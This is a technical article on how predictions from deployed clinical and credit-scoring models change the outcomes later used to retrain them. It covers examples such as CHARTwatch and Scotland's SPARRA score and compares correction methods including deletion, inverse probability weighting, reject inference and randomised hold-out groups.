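Ordinary monitoring can't distinguish changes caused by a model from other changes. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) introduces a detector meant to tell them apart in a continuous stream of data, but its tests on three data sets used effects the researchers had added themselves.

A more direct approach is to assign predictions at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) explain in *Actions Have Consequences* why comparing people who received different predictions from a model isn't enough. The cancer centre's patients with favourable predictions would live longer than the others even if nobody read the predictions, because their tumours grow more slowly. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so a later difference in outcomes shows that the predictions had an effect.

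They also derive how many cases the test needs. If *s* is the sum of the two groups' event rates and *d* is the difference between them, the minimum number in each group at the usual 5% significance level is

*N* = 3.84 × *s*(2 − *s*) / (2*d*²).

On ward A, where acting on the alert cut the risk from 40% to 10%, the test would need at least 16 patients per group. If acting on the alert had cut the risk only to 36%, the test would need at least about 1,130 per group. With these minimums, the test would still miss a real effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the effect requires roughly twice as many patients.

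Few hospitals could give patients random predictions, and Gower-Winter and Krempl recognise the ethical problem. But the formula is useful for any fair comparison of two equal groups, because it shows when finding no difference is only weak evidence that there was no effect. A test with 200 patients per group would probably miss the effect of an alert that prevents one event in ten. The test also assumes that predictions affect everyone similarly, so it could miss the effects of an alert that helps some patients and harms others.

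### What happened after 100 alerts in Toronto

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, a 2025 conference poster by Colacci, Adam and colleagues, is the closest thing to a measurement in a working hospital. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto began using a model called CHARTwatch in October 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards would deteriorate. According to *From compute to care*, the model runs every hour and sends an alert about each high-risk patient to the phones of the doctors and the nurse in charge. Doctors can also see every patient's risk group in the software they use to organise their work, so CHARTwatch may influence care even when it sends no alert.

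The hospital wanted to know whether retraining the model on recent records would make it worse. Colacci and colleagues surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. They classed 36 of the alerts as expected, 30 as ones the clinicians agreed with and 34 as ones the clinicians disagreed with. Agreement was associated with later actions, such as tests and treatment.

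They then simulated retraining with different assumptions about how often an alert saves a patient. The simulation that best matched CHARTwatch's observed performance assumed that alerts save a patient 10% of the time and that the model identifies 70% of the patients who would deteriorate. With these settings, each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes accumulated. For example, an AUC of 0.80 that fell by 0.015 at each of five retrainings would end at 0.725.

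This is much milder than the loss of AUC that Vaid and colleagues found after a single retraining. The patients, models and updating methods differed, and the neglect of low-scoring patients in the earlier simulation may explain part of the gap.

Colacci and colleagues also tested the simple remedy of removing every patient who had an alert but did not deteriorate, since the alert might have saved them. They concluded that this may help. However, it removes the false alarms as well as the rescued patients. On ward A, it would delete the 90 patients who did well and keep the 10 who went into shock, so the new model would predict shock for all such patients, when the untreated risk was 40%. The model might still rank patients well, but its predicted risks would be far too high.

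The poster's surveys and chart reviews cover real alerts, but the effects of retraining are simulated. No full paper seems to have followed. The 10% rate is also uncertain, because a chart doesn't show what would have happened without the alert. Even if reviewers could judge this perfectly, finding 10 rescued patients among 100 would be consistent with a true rate from about 5% to 18%. The study is still a useful model for other hospitals, since most could review 100 alerts and run a survey.

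### Four checks, in order

An organisation can use these methods in order, starting with the easiest. The first two detect signs that the model has changed outcomes, the third estimates the size of the effect, and the last shows whether the effect matters for retraining.

One test compares outcomes when people followed a recommendation with outcomes when they overrode it. The cases should have similar risk scores, because people override low-risk alerts more often. Suppose that, among patients with scores between 60 and 70, 12% deteriorated when doctors followed the alert and 30% when they overrode it. This suggests that following the alerts prevented some patients from deteriorating. The true effect is probably larger than the gap if doctors mostly override alerts for patients who look well, and probably smaller, possibly zero, if they mostly override them for patients who are already dying.

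A sharp cut-off allows a better comparison. Patients who score 49 and 51 are much alike, but if the cut-off is 50, only those who score 51 trigger an alert. Event rates normally rise with the score, so a sudden drop just above 50 is good evidence that the alert prevents events, provided that no other rule uses the same cut-off. A sudden jump would suggest that the response to the alert causes events. A lender can't make this comparison for repayment if it rejects everyone below its cut-off, because it has no outcomes for them.

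**2. The organisation can compare the periods before and after deployment.** It runs the model on its older records to find the scores patients would have received, then compares actions and outcomes at the same score. If the treatment rate didn't change, the model probably had little effect on outcomes, though it may have changed which patients received treatment or how soon.

Changes in outcomes are harder to interpret. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* covers alerts about drugs that can worsen kidney injury. Among patients whose doctors received no alert, 26.8% had one of the bad outcomes counted in the trial. The rate among 1,074 comparable patients in earlier records was 16.8%. The investigators thought patients were sicker during the pandemic. Anyone who simply compared the two periods would have wrongly attributed the ten-point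 rise to the alerts, since it occurred among patients whose doctors received none.

Wards that don't use the model can help separate its effect from other changes. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, the main evaluation of CHARTwatch compared 13,649 general medicine admissions, from before and after its introduction, with 8,470 admissions to wards without its alerts. Suppose the event rate for high-scoring patients falls from 40% to 25% on the wards with alerts and from 40% to 35% on the others. If the two sets of wards would otherwise have changed in the same way, the alerts account for about 10 of the 15 percentage points. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen clinicians and not to others.

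**3. Estimating the share of events averted.** In this example, the event rate without the alerts would have been about 35%, so the alerts averted 10 of every 35 events, or 29%. The organisation should then check whether other evidence gives a similar answer. Suppose the share of high-scoring patients who received treatment rose from 30% to 70%, and clinical trials show that the treatment prevents half of the events. If the patients are otherwise similar, the event rate should fall from 85% to 65% of what it would be if no one were treated, so the alerts averted about 24% of the events. A review of 100 charts might give an estimate of 15%.

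These figures may differ, and averaging them would hide the uncertainty. It is better to use the whole range, here 15% to 29%, in the last check, and to widen it if the estimates come from few patients. If the model's advice leads people to withhold something useful, the organisation should instead estimate how many bad outcomes the advice caused.

**4. The developer simulates retraining across that range.** The simulation should start with records that predate the model and any other model that could have affected the same outcome. The developer changes the outcomes of flagged patients at the lowest plausible rate, retrains the model exactly as planned, and tests it on separate records with their original outcomes. It then repeats this at the middle and highest rates, for as many rounds of retraining as the organisation expects.

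The results should include false positives, missed cases and calibration at the threshold staff will use, as well as the AUC. If the retrained model remains acceptable at the highest rate, the organisation can reasonably retrain on its records as they are. If the model is unacceptable at the lowest rate, the records need correction first. If it becomes unacceptable somewhere between the two, reviewing more charts or adding comparison wards is probably worthwhile, because a better estimate of the rate could show whether the records need correction.

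## Correcting records already collected

If the simulation shows that retraining would spoil a model, the organisation can delete suspect records, change how much each record counts, fill in missing outcomes, or keep using the old model alongside the new one. Deletion requires the least data, only the old model's predictions and the labels on file.

### Discarding suspect cases

Adam and colleagues tried three ways of discarding records in their intensive-care simulation, where patients die when doctors believe a wrong prediction of death. The earlier batch of 1,000 patients shows how the methods differ. When doctors fully trust the model, the batch has 100 unavoidable deaths and 180 caused by the model's false positives. Suppose the model also flagged 70 of the 100 patients whose deaths were unavoidable, for a total of 250 flagged patients.

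One method deletes the records of every patient the model flagged. This removes all 180 wrong labels, along with 70 correct ones. The remaining 750 labels are correct, but only 30 of them (4%) are deaths, and none are for patients the model rated very ill. The developer has to rely on the original training data to learn what happens to such patients.

Another method deletes deaths at random. The developer compares the share of deaths in the new batch (28%) with the share in the original data (10%), assumes that the excess consists of errors, and deletes that many deaths, here 180. On average, about 116 of these are wrongly labeled and 64 are correctly labeled. The batch now contains 100 deaths, which is the right number, but 64 of them are still the model's mistakes.

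The last method deletes the records of the flagged patients with the lowest scores, on the theory that someone just over the threshold is more likely to be a false positive than someone far above it. This works only if the model's original predictions are well calibrated and the patient population has not changed.

Adam and colleagues compared all three with an ideal method that deletes every incorrect label and no others, which is possible only in a simulation. With random forests and XGBoost, deleting every flagged patient came closest to the ideal. Random deletion was nearly as good, and deleting low-scoring patients was worse than random. The order was the same when the initial false positive rate was 5% instead of 20%.

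The researchers suspected that the assumptions behind the last method had failed. Their formula may also have contributed, because the printed version multiplies the excess share of deaths by the number of flagged patients instead of the size of the whole batch. In this example, it would delete 45 patients when 180 have wrong labels.

Deleting every flagged patient may not work as well at other hospitals. On these data it raised the AUC even without a feedback loop, so part of the benefit came from something other than removing wrong labels. Random deletion can fail because it assumes the true death rate hasn't changed. If an epidemic raised the rate from 10% to 15% and the model had caused no deaths, the developer would delete 50 genuine deaths from every 1,000 records.

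Sometimes no deletion is necessary. When Adam and colleagues repeated the experiment on simple artificial data with ten features, the model got worse at first but recovered as correct labels accumulated. They attributed the recovery to the simplicity of the task, and intensive-care records are much more complicated.

### Why deletion can ruin predicted risks

Deletion is riskier when an alert prevents the event it predicts. Suppose 100 patients trigger an alert, 30 of them would deteriorate without treatment, and treatment prevents this in 3 of the 30. The recorded risk is then 27%, compared with an untreated risk of 30%. When Colacci and colleagues simulated retraining CHARTwatch, they deleted every alerted patient who did not deteriorate. Doing the same here would leave 27 patients and a recorded risk of 100%. It would remove 70 accurate records along with the 3 misleading ones, and increase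 the error from 3 percentage points to 70.

This can leave the model's ranking of patients unchanged. Suppose another 900 patients triggered no alert and 45 of them deteriorated, a risk of 5%. From the full records, the model learns a risk of 27% for patients with an alert and 5% for those without. From the reduced records, it learns 100% and 5%. Patients with an alert rank higher either way, so the AUC on an untouched test set is the same. A hospital that uses the model only to decide whom to see first may not notice the difference. But a doctor who weighs a drug's side effects against a predicted risk of 100% will treat far too many people.

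More generally, if the developer keeps every event but only a share *k* of the non-events, a true risk of *p* becomes

*p* / [*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)].

When *k* is one half, a risk of 30% becomes 46% and a risk of 60% becomes 75%. Both are too high, but they stay in the right order, as risks always do when *k* is the same for everyone. Deleting only alerted patients makes *k* zero for them but not for others, so every alerted patient appears in the new records to have a risk of 100%, whether the true risk is 30% or 80%. The order can also be wrong between wards. If one ward sends alerts at a risk of 30% and another at 60%, a patient on the first with a risk of 40% will appear to be in more danger than one on the second with a risk of 55%.

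Deleting cases because of something known before the outcome is safer than deleting patients because they did well, which changes the risk estimated from the remaining records. If the developer deletes all 100 alerted patients, whatever happened to them, the records no longer contain any such patients, but the 5% for everyone else is still correct. The developer can then take the missing patients from records that predate the model, as in the method that worked best for Adam and colleagues.

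A hospital that can roughly estimate how many events the alert prevented can keep all of the records. In this example treatment averted 10% of the events, so the developer can weight each recorded event among alerted patients by 30/27, or 1.11, and each non-event by 70/73, or 0.96. The weighted records then show 30 events in 100 patients. Even a rough estimate is better than deleting the records. If the hospital knew only that treatment averted between none and a third of the events, the corrected risk would lie between 27% and 40.5%. This method assumes that treatment works equally well for all alerted patients. If it works best for one group, that group's corrected risk will still be too low.

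Whichever method the developer chooses, the test data need separate treatment. If someone deletes the records of all alerted patients who did well from the test data, a model that predicts a 100% risk for alerted patients will look perfectly calibrated.

### Weighting by follow probability

Weighting can also correct for people following recommendations more often in some cases than in others. This requires a record of whether they followed each recommendation, and enough information about each case to estimate how likely they were to follow it.

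Suppose a system recommends action A in 1,000 cases, of which 800 are routine and 200 are difficult. A succeeds 90% of the time in routine cases and 40% of the time in difficult ones. People follow the advice in 90% of the routine cases and 30% of the difficult ones.

| | Routine | Difficult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Recommendation followed | 720 | 60 | 780 |
| Successes among these | 648 | 24 | 672 |
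| Weight of each followed case | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 1/0.3 = 3.33 | |
| Weighted successes | 720 | 80 | 800 |

A succeeded in 672 of the 780 cases where people followed the recommendation, or 86%. If people had followed it every time, A would have succeeded in 720 routine cases and 80 difficult ones, or 80% of all 1,000 cases. The records overstate A's success rate because routine cases are 92% of the followed cases but only 80% of all cases.

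The weights undo this. If there are *n* cases of some kind, with a follow probability of *f* and a success rate of *s* for A, the records contain *n* × *f* × *s* successes. Dividing by *f* gives *n* × *s*, the number there would have been if people had always followed the advice. Adding these up over all kinds of case and dividing by the total number of cases, *N*, gives

estimated success rate of A = (1/*N*) × the sum of 1/*f* over all followed cases that succeeded.

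Each difficult case in which somebody followed the advice counts as 3.33 cases, because it represents itself and the 2.33 similar cases in which somebody overrode the advice. Statisticians call this method inverse probability weighting.

With only two kinds of case, the analyst could get the same answer by averaging the two success rates in proportion to the number of cases of each kind. Weights become useful when cases differ in dozens of ways and there are too few of each kind to average. The analyst then fits a model that predicts whether people will follow a recommendation, and uses its output as *f*.

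A developer can train a new model with the same weights by multiplying each case's error by its weight. This may change little if the model's inputs include the case's difficulty and it is flexible enough to use that information, because it can then learn the 90% and the 40% from the unweighted records. Weighting matters more if the model is too simple to represent the difference, or if difficulty is recorded later but unknown when the system makes its recommendation. It also matters whenever someone wants a single figure for how well the advice works.

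Choosing between A and an alternative requires correcting the success rates of both. Suppose people who override the advice take action B, which succeeds in 85% of routine cases and 60% of difficult ones. The records contain 80 routine overrides with 68 successes and 140 difficult ones with 84, so B's recorded success rate is 69%, and A seems better by 17 percentage points before either rate is corrected. Weighting the overrides by 1/(1 − *f*), which is 10 for routine cases and 1.43 for difficult ones, raises B's rate to 80%, which equals A's corrected rate, so the two actions are equally good on average.

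But a system that recommended A in routine cases and B in difficult ones would succeed 84% of the time. Even after weighting, the organisation should compare the actions separately for each kind of case.

### When weighting fails

Weighting can't help if people never follow the recommendation in some kind of case, because there are no outcomes to weight. Having very few outcomes is almost as bad. If people had followed the advice in only 2 of the 200 difficult cases, each of those 2 would have a weight of 100. The estimate for A would be 72% if neither succeeded, 82% if one did and 92% if both did.

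Analysts often limit the largest weights to avoid such swings. If the maximum weight is 10 and the analyst divides by the total weight instead of *N*, the three possible estimates are 88%, 89% and 90%. These are close together but far from the true 80%, because the difficult cases now hardly count. An analyst who reports a capped estimate should say how many cases the cap affected and check how much the estimate changes with a different cap.

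Even moderate weights cost some precision. In the main example, the 780 followed cases give an estimate about as precise as 643 equally weighted ones would. (The usual approximation divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights.)

The other failure is harder to detect. Suppose half of the 200 difficult patients are frail, and doctors can see this but don't record it. A succeeds in 20% of the frail patients and 60% of the others. Doctors follow the advice for 10 frail patients and 50 of the others, so the follow probability for difficult cases is still 30%. The records show 32 successes among these 60 patients, from which weighting estimates about 107 successes among all 200. The true number is 80. The overall estimate is therefore 82.7% instead of 80%.

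The analyst could not detect this error from the records. If doctors had recorded frailty, the analyst could have used weights of 10 and 2, and the estimate would have been correct. It therefore helps to record why people override recommendations, since a reason that appears often may be the missing variable.

An analyst can calculate limits on A's success rate without assuming anything about why people overrode the advice. In the main example, A succeeded in 672 cases, and nobody knows whether it would have succeeded in the 220 overrides. If A were always followed, its success rate would therefore have to lie between 67.2%, if all 220 would have failed, and 89.2%, if all would have succeeded. This range is wide, but it is enough to prefer A to an action known to succeed less than 67% of the time, and it shows how much the weighted estimate depends on its assumption about the overrides.

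### Doubly robust estimation

Instead of weighting, an analyst can fit a model that predicts the outcome of A for every case, including the overrides, and average its predictions. This goes wrong if the outcome model is wrong, while weighting goes wrong if the follow probabilities are wrong. Doubly robust estimation combines the two so that only one has to be right. The analyst starts with the average predicted outcome and adds a correction based on the model's errors in the followed cases, with each error divided by the follow probability:

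estimate = average of [*m* + *F* × (*y* − *m*) / *f*].

Here *m* is the predicted chance of success with A, *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *F* is 1 if the person followed the advice and 0 otherwise.

In the example, a crude outcome model might predict an 86% chance of success for every case. It would then predict 619.2 successes in the followed routine cases, compared with 648 actual successes, and 51.6 in the followed difficult cases, compared with 24. Dividing each difference (actual minus predicted) by the correct follow probability gives +32 for routine cases and −92 for difficult ones, a net correction of −60 successes in 1,000 cases. This lowers the estimate from 86% to 80%.

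Suppose instead that the outcome model correctly predicts 90% and 40%, but the analyst wrongly uses a follow probability of 78% for every case. The model's errors in each group add up to zero, so weighting them with the wrong probability still gives a correction of zero, and the estimate is again 80%. If the outcome model and the follow probabilities are both wrong in these ways, the estimate is back at 86%.

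The name "doubly robust" can make people too confident in the method. It protects against a badly fitted model, but not against unrecorded frailty, which would distort both parts. If people never followed the advice in difficult cases, the estimate for those cases would depend entirely on the outcome model, with no observed outcomes to correct it.

### Estimating outcomes for rejected loan applicants

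Lenders that reject everyone below a cut-off cannot use weighting for those applicants. Some instead estimate the missing outcomes using one of several methods known as reject inference.

The simplest method is to label every rejected applicant as having defaulted. This guarantees that the new model will agree with the old one about whom to reject, even where the old one was wrong. A more common method is to fit a model to the accepted applicants, use it to predict outcomes for the rejected ones, and then train a new model on both groups.

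The result depends on how the lender turns predictions into labels. Suppose 100 rejected applicants each have a predicted default risk of 30%. If the lender labels anyone below 50% as a good borrower, it adds 100 repayments and no defaults, although the predictions imply 30 defaults. To avoid this, it can enter each applicant twice, as a default with a weight of 0.3 and as a repayment with a weight of 0.7.

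That is more consistent, but it may not improve the model. If both models are ordinary logistic regressions with the same inputs, the added records match the first model's predictions exactly, so the best-fitting coefficients don't change. If the lender treats the added records as real observations, it will also overestimate the precision of its estimates. Reject inference can improve the model only if it adds information or an assumption that the accepted loans did not supply.

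Some lenders assume that rejected applicants are riskier than accepted ones with the same score. Suppose 300 people have scores just above the cut-off. Loan officers approve 200, of whom 20 default, and reject the other 100. If the lender assumes the rejected applicants would have defaulted at the same 10% rate, the estimated default rate for the whole group is 10%. If it assumes a rate 1.5 times as high, the estimate rises to 11.7%, and if it assumes a rate three times as high, to 16.7%. The estimate depends on the multiplier the lender chooses, which it cannot check against its own repayment records.

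Information from outside the lender's own records is better. For example, a credit bureau may have a record of whether a rejected applicant borrowed elsewhere and repaid. But only people whom another lender approved will have such a record, and their loans may have differed in size or interest rate. Approving a few applicants at random would provide more direct evidence.

If Monedo had assumed that rejected applicants would default as often as its ordinary borrowers, it would have estimated about half the default rate implied by its random loans. Using applicants' scores would have closed part of that gap, but how much depends on how well a model fitted to safer borrowers predicts defaults among riskier ones.

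### Overrides on each side of the cut-off

Lenders and bank regulators distinguish two kinds of override. Where a higher score means a safer applicant, a high-side override is when the lender rejects someone who scored above the cut-off, and a low-side override is when it approves someone who scored below it. The 100 rejections in the last example were high-side overrides.

Low-side overrides produce outcomes for some people whom the scorecard would have rejected, but officers choose these people for a reason, such as a long history with the bank, so they may not represent the others below the cut-off. Suppose 1,000 people score below the cut-off and officers approve 50 of them, of whom 5 default. A lender that applied this 10% rate to all 1,000 would expect 100 defaults. If the other 950 would have defaulted at a rate of 30%, the true figure is 290.

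When officers have good judgement, both kinds of override make borrowers with a given score look safer than applicants with that score. Above the cut-off, officers have rejected some of the riskiest applicants, and below it they have approved some of the safest. A model trained on the results will therefore underestimate risk on both sides of the cut-off, so the errors won't cancel out.

The lender can reduce the problem by recording the reason for each override and analysing overrides separately by reason. If officers approved some low-scoring applicants because of a long banking history, the lender can add that history to the model and use these loans to learn about similar customers. These loans still provide little evidence about low-scoring applicants without that history. Loans approved because a manager wanted to meet a sales target may be more representative of low-scoring applicants,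 since the reason has less to do with whether the borrower will repay.

A lender should not judge reject inference by how well the new model predicts the outcomes the method filled in for rejected applicants, because that tests the model against the lender's own assumptions. Even when done well, reject inference may help less than better model evaluation does, as Kozodoi and colleagues found.

### Keeping Scotland's old risk score

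None of these methods could easily correct the Scottish health service's records, because almost every record came from a period when doctors could see the old model's scores. The model, SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Readmission and Admission), estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland introduced version 3 in 2012–13 and calculates the scores every month. General practitioners (GPs) can use them to decide who needs extra care.

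*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes the development of version 4. The researchers started with health records for 5.8 million people from 2013 to 2018 and kept 4.8 million people after exclusions. Most people appear more than once because the researchers took their records at up to three dates. For 9% of these records, an emergency admission or death followed within a year.

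Version 4 had an AUC of 0.799, compared with 0.781 for version 3. Of the 50,000 people each version rated riskiest, version 4's list included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission or die. Liley and colleagues also estimated that, if a fifth of admissions are avoidable, GPs using version 4 instead of version 3 could prevent 3,000 admissions by helping about 1,500 fewer people.

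Version 3 of SPARRA was trained mostly on records of ordinary care, since earlier versions had covered less than 30% of the population. Version 4 was trained on records from a period when GPs could act on version 3's scores, so it may underestimate the risk some patients would face without extra care. For example, version 3 might give a patient a score of 40% and version 4 a score of 25%, because GPs follow up more closely when they see the higher score. If version 4 replaces version 3, GPs may do less for such patients.

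Liley and colleagues write that GPs would ideally see both scores, act on version 3 first, and then use version 4 to judge the remaining risk. They considered this impractical and proposed showing GPs the higher of the two scores. The patient in the example would keep the score of 40%. If version 3 gave another patient 10% and version 4 gave the same patient 30%, perhaps because version 4 makes better use of prescription data, the GP would see 30%.

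The paper describes a "mild loss" of AUC and calibration from this fix. One reason is that the higher of two imperfect estimates tends to be too high. Suppose a patient's true risk is 20% and each version independently gives either 15% or 25%, with equal probability. Each version is right on average, but the higher score is 25% three times out of four, so it averages 22.5%. If the health service added a version 5 of the same quality and again took the highest score, the average would be 23.75%. The fix is therefore less suitable for a model that its developers update often.

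Taking the higher score also preserves version 3's mistakes whenever they were too high. Where the two versions differed by more than 10 percentage points, version 4 matched the outcomes better, but its lower scores weren't necessarily improvements. GPs were using version 3 when those outcomes occurred, so every admission it helped to prevent made its score look too high. The same bias may have inflated version 4's advantage in AUC and in the count of 4,000, and the data can't show by how much.

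The two scores also predict slightly different outcomes. Version 3 predicts only emergency admissions, while version 4 predicts an emergency admission or a death. Deaths without an earlier admission that year made up 5% of the events, so the difference has little effect for most people, though it could matter for those dying at home.

### Whether acting on the score reduces admissions

Taking the higher score makes sense only if GPs act on SPARRA and their actions reduce admissions. Some GPs do act on it. *Adoption Strategies and Workarounds in the Evolution of Information Infrastructures*, a study of the summaries that Scottish GPs share with other health services, found that some practices used SPARRA to decide which patients might benefit from a summary and whether existing summaries needed updating. A few GPs found SPARRA restrictive because it draws mainly on hospital data.

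It is less certain that such actions reduce admissions. *Emergency admission Predictive RIsk Stratification Models*, the protocol for a study of similar scores in England, reports that emergency admissions increased when practices in South Wales introduced such scores. Perhaps GPs who looked more closely at high-risk patients found more problems that needed hospital treatment. If the same happened in Scotland, version 4 overestimates these patients' risks, and showing the higher score would preserve the error.

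Records of which GPs had opened the scores might help settle this. GPs need approval to see the scores, so some presumably never did, and their patients could serve as a comparison group. Practices that use the scores probably differ from those that don't, so the analyst would have to compare how admissions changed in each group after version 3 arrived.

Public Health Scotland can at least avoid repeated rounds of retraining. It used version 3 for about a decade without refitting it, and it plans to do the same with version 4, calculating new scores each month from patients' latest records. To see whether a fixed model would stay accurate, Liley and colleagues trained one on data up to May 2014 and tested it at five dates between May 2015 and May 2017. Its performance did not significantly decline. This is encouraging, but GPs were using version 3 throughout that period, so the test can't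 show how version 4 would perform once GPs respond to its scores.

It is unclear whether GPs will see the higher of the two scores. Liley and Thoma called it a "possible solution" in a 2023 presentation, *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, and the 2024 paper proposed it without reporting a decision. In April 2026, the web page of the developers, the Vallejos Group, also titled *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, still described the deployment of version 4 as coming soon. It said that version 4 would replace version 3 and did not mention combining them.

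## Collecting evidence that the recommendations did not shape

Correcting old records, such as those behind Scotland's emergency-admission score, requires assumptions about how people responded to the advice. The alternative is to collect new records that the advice did not influence, which means withholding or varying it for some people.

### Questions that existing records cannot answer

Suppose that 30% of patients with a certain condition deteriorated before a hospital introduced a risk score, and that 20% do five years later. The underlying risk may still be 30%, with doctors who act on the score preventing a third of the cases. Or better nursing may have lowered the risk to 20%, and the score makes no difference. Both explanations fit the records, but the next model should predict 30% if the first is true and 20% if the second is.

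Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues make this argument in general terms. Recent records show the risk with a score in use, and older records show the risk before the score was introduced. Neither shows what the risk would be today without a score, unless it is known how the risk has changed since then. Treatment records may not be enough either, because doctors rarely decide on the score alone and it is hard to tell how much it contributed. Patients who had a score but no treatment are a poor substitute, since doctors usually had a reason not to treat them.

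Another obstacle is that a score is usually a fixed function of the recorded facts, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out. Two patients with identical records get identical scores, so the hospital can't compare them to find out what effect a different score would have had. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) shows that randomness in the predictions solves this problem, because similar people then receive different predictions. If predictions affect outcomes only through a yes-or-no decision, randomising the decision is enough.

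### Who goes without a score

In 2021, Liley and colleagues suggested keeping a hold-out group of patients whose doctors receive no score. These patients can have any treatment available to other patients, and the developer trains the next model only on their records. That model therefore estimates the risk under ordinary care.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of choosing the hold-out set. Picking individual patients at random gives the fairest sample. But each doctor then has some patients with scores and some without, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that the doctor may learn which kinds of patient score highly and apply that knowledge to the patients without scores.

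Picking whole clinics or hospitals at random reduces this problem and gives everyone at a clinic the same care. But a handful of clinics may not represent the country, and patients' care then depends on where they live. Asking for volunteers gives patients a choice, but volunteers tend to differ from other people and there may be too few of them. The new model could then be least accurate for the groups that rarely volunteer.

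The group can be temporary. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues would choose a new group for each update and collect its data shortly beforehand, so that the data are recent. In one of their simulations, the hold-out period was the last tenth of each cycle. The minimum period depends on how long the outcome takes to observe. A sepsis model might need only a few days per patient, but SPARRA predicts 12 months ahead, so a GP would have to go without a patient's scores for a year.

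Staff must also be able to tell a missing score from a low one. Those who are used to alerts may assume that a patient without one is at low risk, and watch patients with missing scores less closely than they did before the model existed. The new model would then overestimate the risk under ordinary care. A message that the system has not calculated a score would help prevent this.

### How large the group should be

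A larger hold-out group produces a better next model, but more people go without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the trade-off as

total cost = *k*₁ × *n* + *k*₂(*n*) × (*N* − *n*).

Here *N* is the total number of people, *n* is the number held out, and *k*₁ is the average cost for a person without a score. The function *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost for a person whose doctor uses a model trained on *n* hold-out cases. This cost falls as *n* rises, quickly at first and then slowly. Cost can mean anything the organisation wants to reduce, such as deaths or money.

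For example, suppose *N* is 10,000 and the aim is to minimize the number of emergency admissions. Without a score, 10% of people are admitted. With a model trained on *n* cases, the rate is 6% plus 4/*n*.

| People held out | Admissions among them | Admission rate with the new model | Admissions among everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 990 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 50 | 6.8% | 646 | 696 |
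| 1,000 | 100 | 6.4% | 576 | 676 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 6.2% | 496 | 696 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 6.1% | 366 | 766 |

The best size is 1,000. A group 900 people too small leads to 324 extra admissions, while one 900 too large leads to only about 17. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues likewise advise choosing a larger group when in doubt. In this example, the best size is ten times the square root of *N*, so a population of a million would need a group of 10,000, or 1% of people instead of 10%.

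The hospital should also consider keeping its old model. If 6.5% of people are admitted when doctors use the old model, keeping it leads to 650 admissions, and using a hold-out group would lead to more. If the old model has deteriorated and the rate is 7%, using a hold-out group prevents 24 admissions compared with keeping the model.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to the ASPRE score for pre-eclampsia. They imagined a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, so *N* was 400,000. Doctors would give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest predicted risk. The researchers did not have the original data, so they used synthetic data designed to resemble it to estimate how accuracy improves with more cases.

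The best group size was 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), with 8,172 expected cases of pre-eclampsia. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about the shape of *k*₂, gave a best size of 13,313 women, with 8,164 expected cases. The exact size evidently matters little within this range.

The smaller group is 2.6% of the women. The paper gives two slightly different values for the risk without a score, 2.2% and 2.35%, which imply about 17 to 32 extra cases of pre-eclampsia among the women held out. In the text, the risk with aspirin is 63% of the untreated risk, but the formulas multiply by 37%, so the results are for a more effective drug than the text describes.

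Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compared the strategies as the population grows. They measured the excess harm, meaning harm beyond what would occur if doctors knew everyone's true risk. With hold-out groups and suitably frequent updates, this excess can grow in proportion to the population size to the power of two thirds, so a population 1,000 times larger would have only 100 times the excess. If the hospital never updates its model, or retrains it on affected records, the excess grows at least in proportion to the population. The proof assumes that the true risk keeps drifting and that more accurate scores lead to better outcomes. Neither is certain, and SPARRA's developers found no significant decline in a fixed model's performance over the dates they tested.

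### Withholding alerts at random

Following some recommendations prevents the collection of evidence needed to check them. For example, if a model advises against a blood test and the doctor agrees, there is no result to compare with the prediction. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) studied this problem in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, using models that predict whether three common laboratory tests will give abnormal results. When a model predicts either a normal or an abnormal result with near certainty, an alert tells the doctor that the test is probably unnecessary.

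Doctors who follow these alerts cancel the tests whose results are easiest to predict. The remaining results come from harder cases, so the model appears to have got worse. Corbin and colleagues trained each model on 40,000 tests from Stanford's hospitals and clinics, then simulated its use on 10,000 tests from 2020, deleting the result whenever an alert would have appeared. The AUC on the remaining results was up to 20% too low, which they warn might lead a hospital to scrap a successful tool.

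Corbin and colleagues reject using the follow probability to correct this, because following an alert probably depends on facts about the patient that nobody recorded. Suppose alerts advise cancelling 1,000 test orders, of which 50 would give abnormal results. Doctors cancel 900 and go ahead with the other 100, often because they have noticed something that isn't in the records. Of these 100 results, 30 are abnormal. Since doctors followed 90% of the alerts, only one order in ten produced a result. An analyst making the correction would therefore count each result ten times and estimate 300 abnormal results, six times the true number.

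Their solution is to withhold some alerts at random. If the software withholds 100 of the 1,000 alerts, doctors order those tests as usual, and on average 5 of the results are abnormal. Each alert has exactly a 10% chance of being withheld, so each result again counts ten times, which gives an estimate of 50 abnormal results among all 1,000 tests. The analyst must ignore tests that doctors ordered despite an alert, because those tests are not a random sample.

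In the simulations, this method recovered the true AUC on average at every alert threshold and withholding rate tested. The estimates varied more when the software withheld fewer alerts. The estimate in the example could likewise be anywhere from 10 to 90, because anything from 1 to 9 abnormal results among the 100 would be unsurprising.

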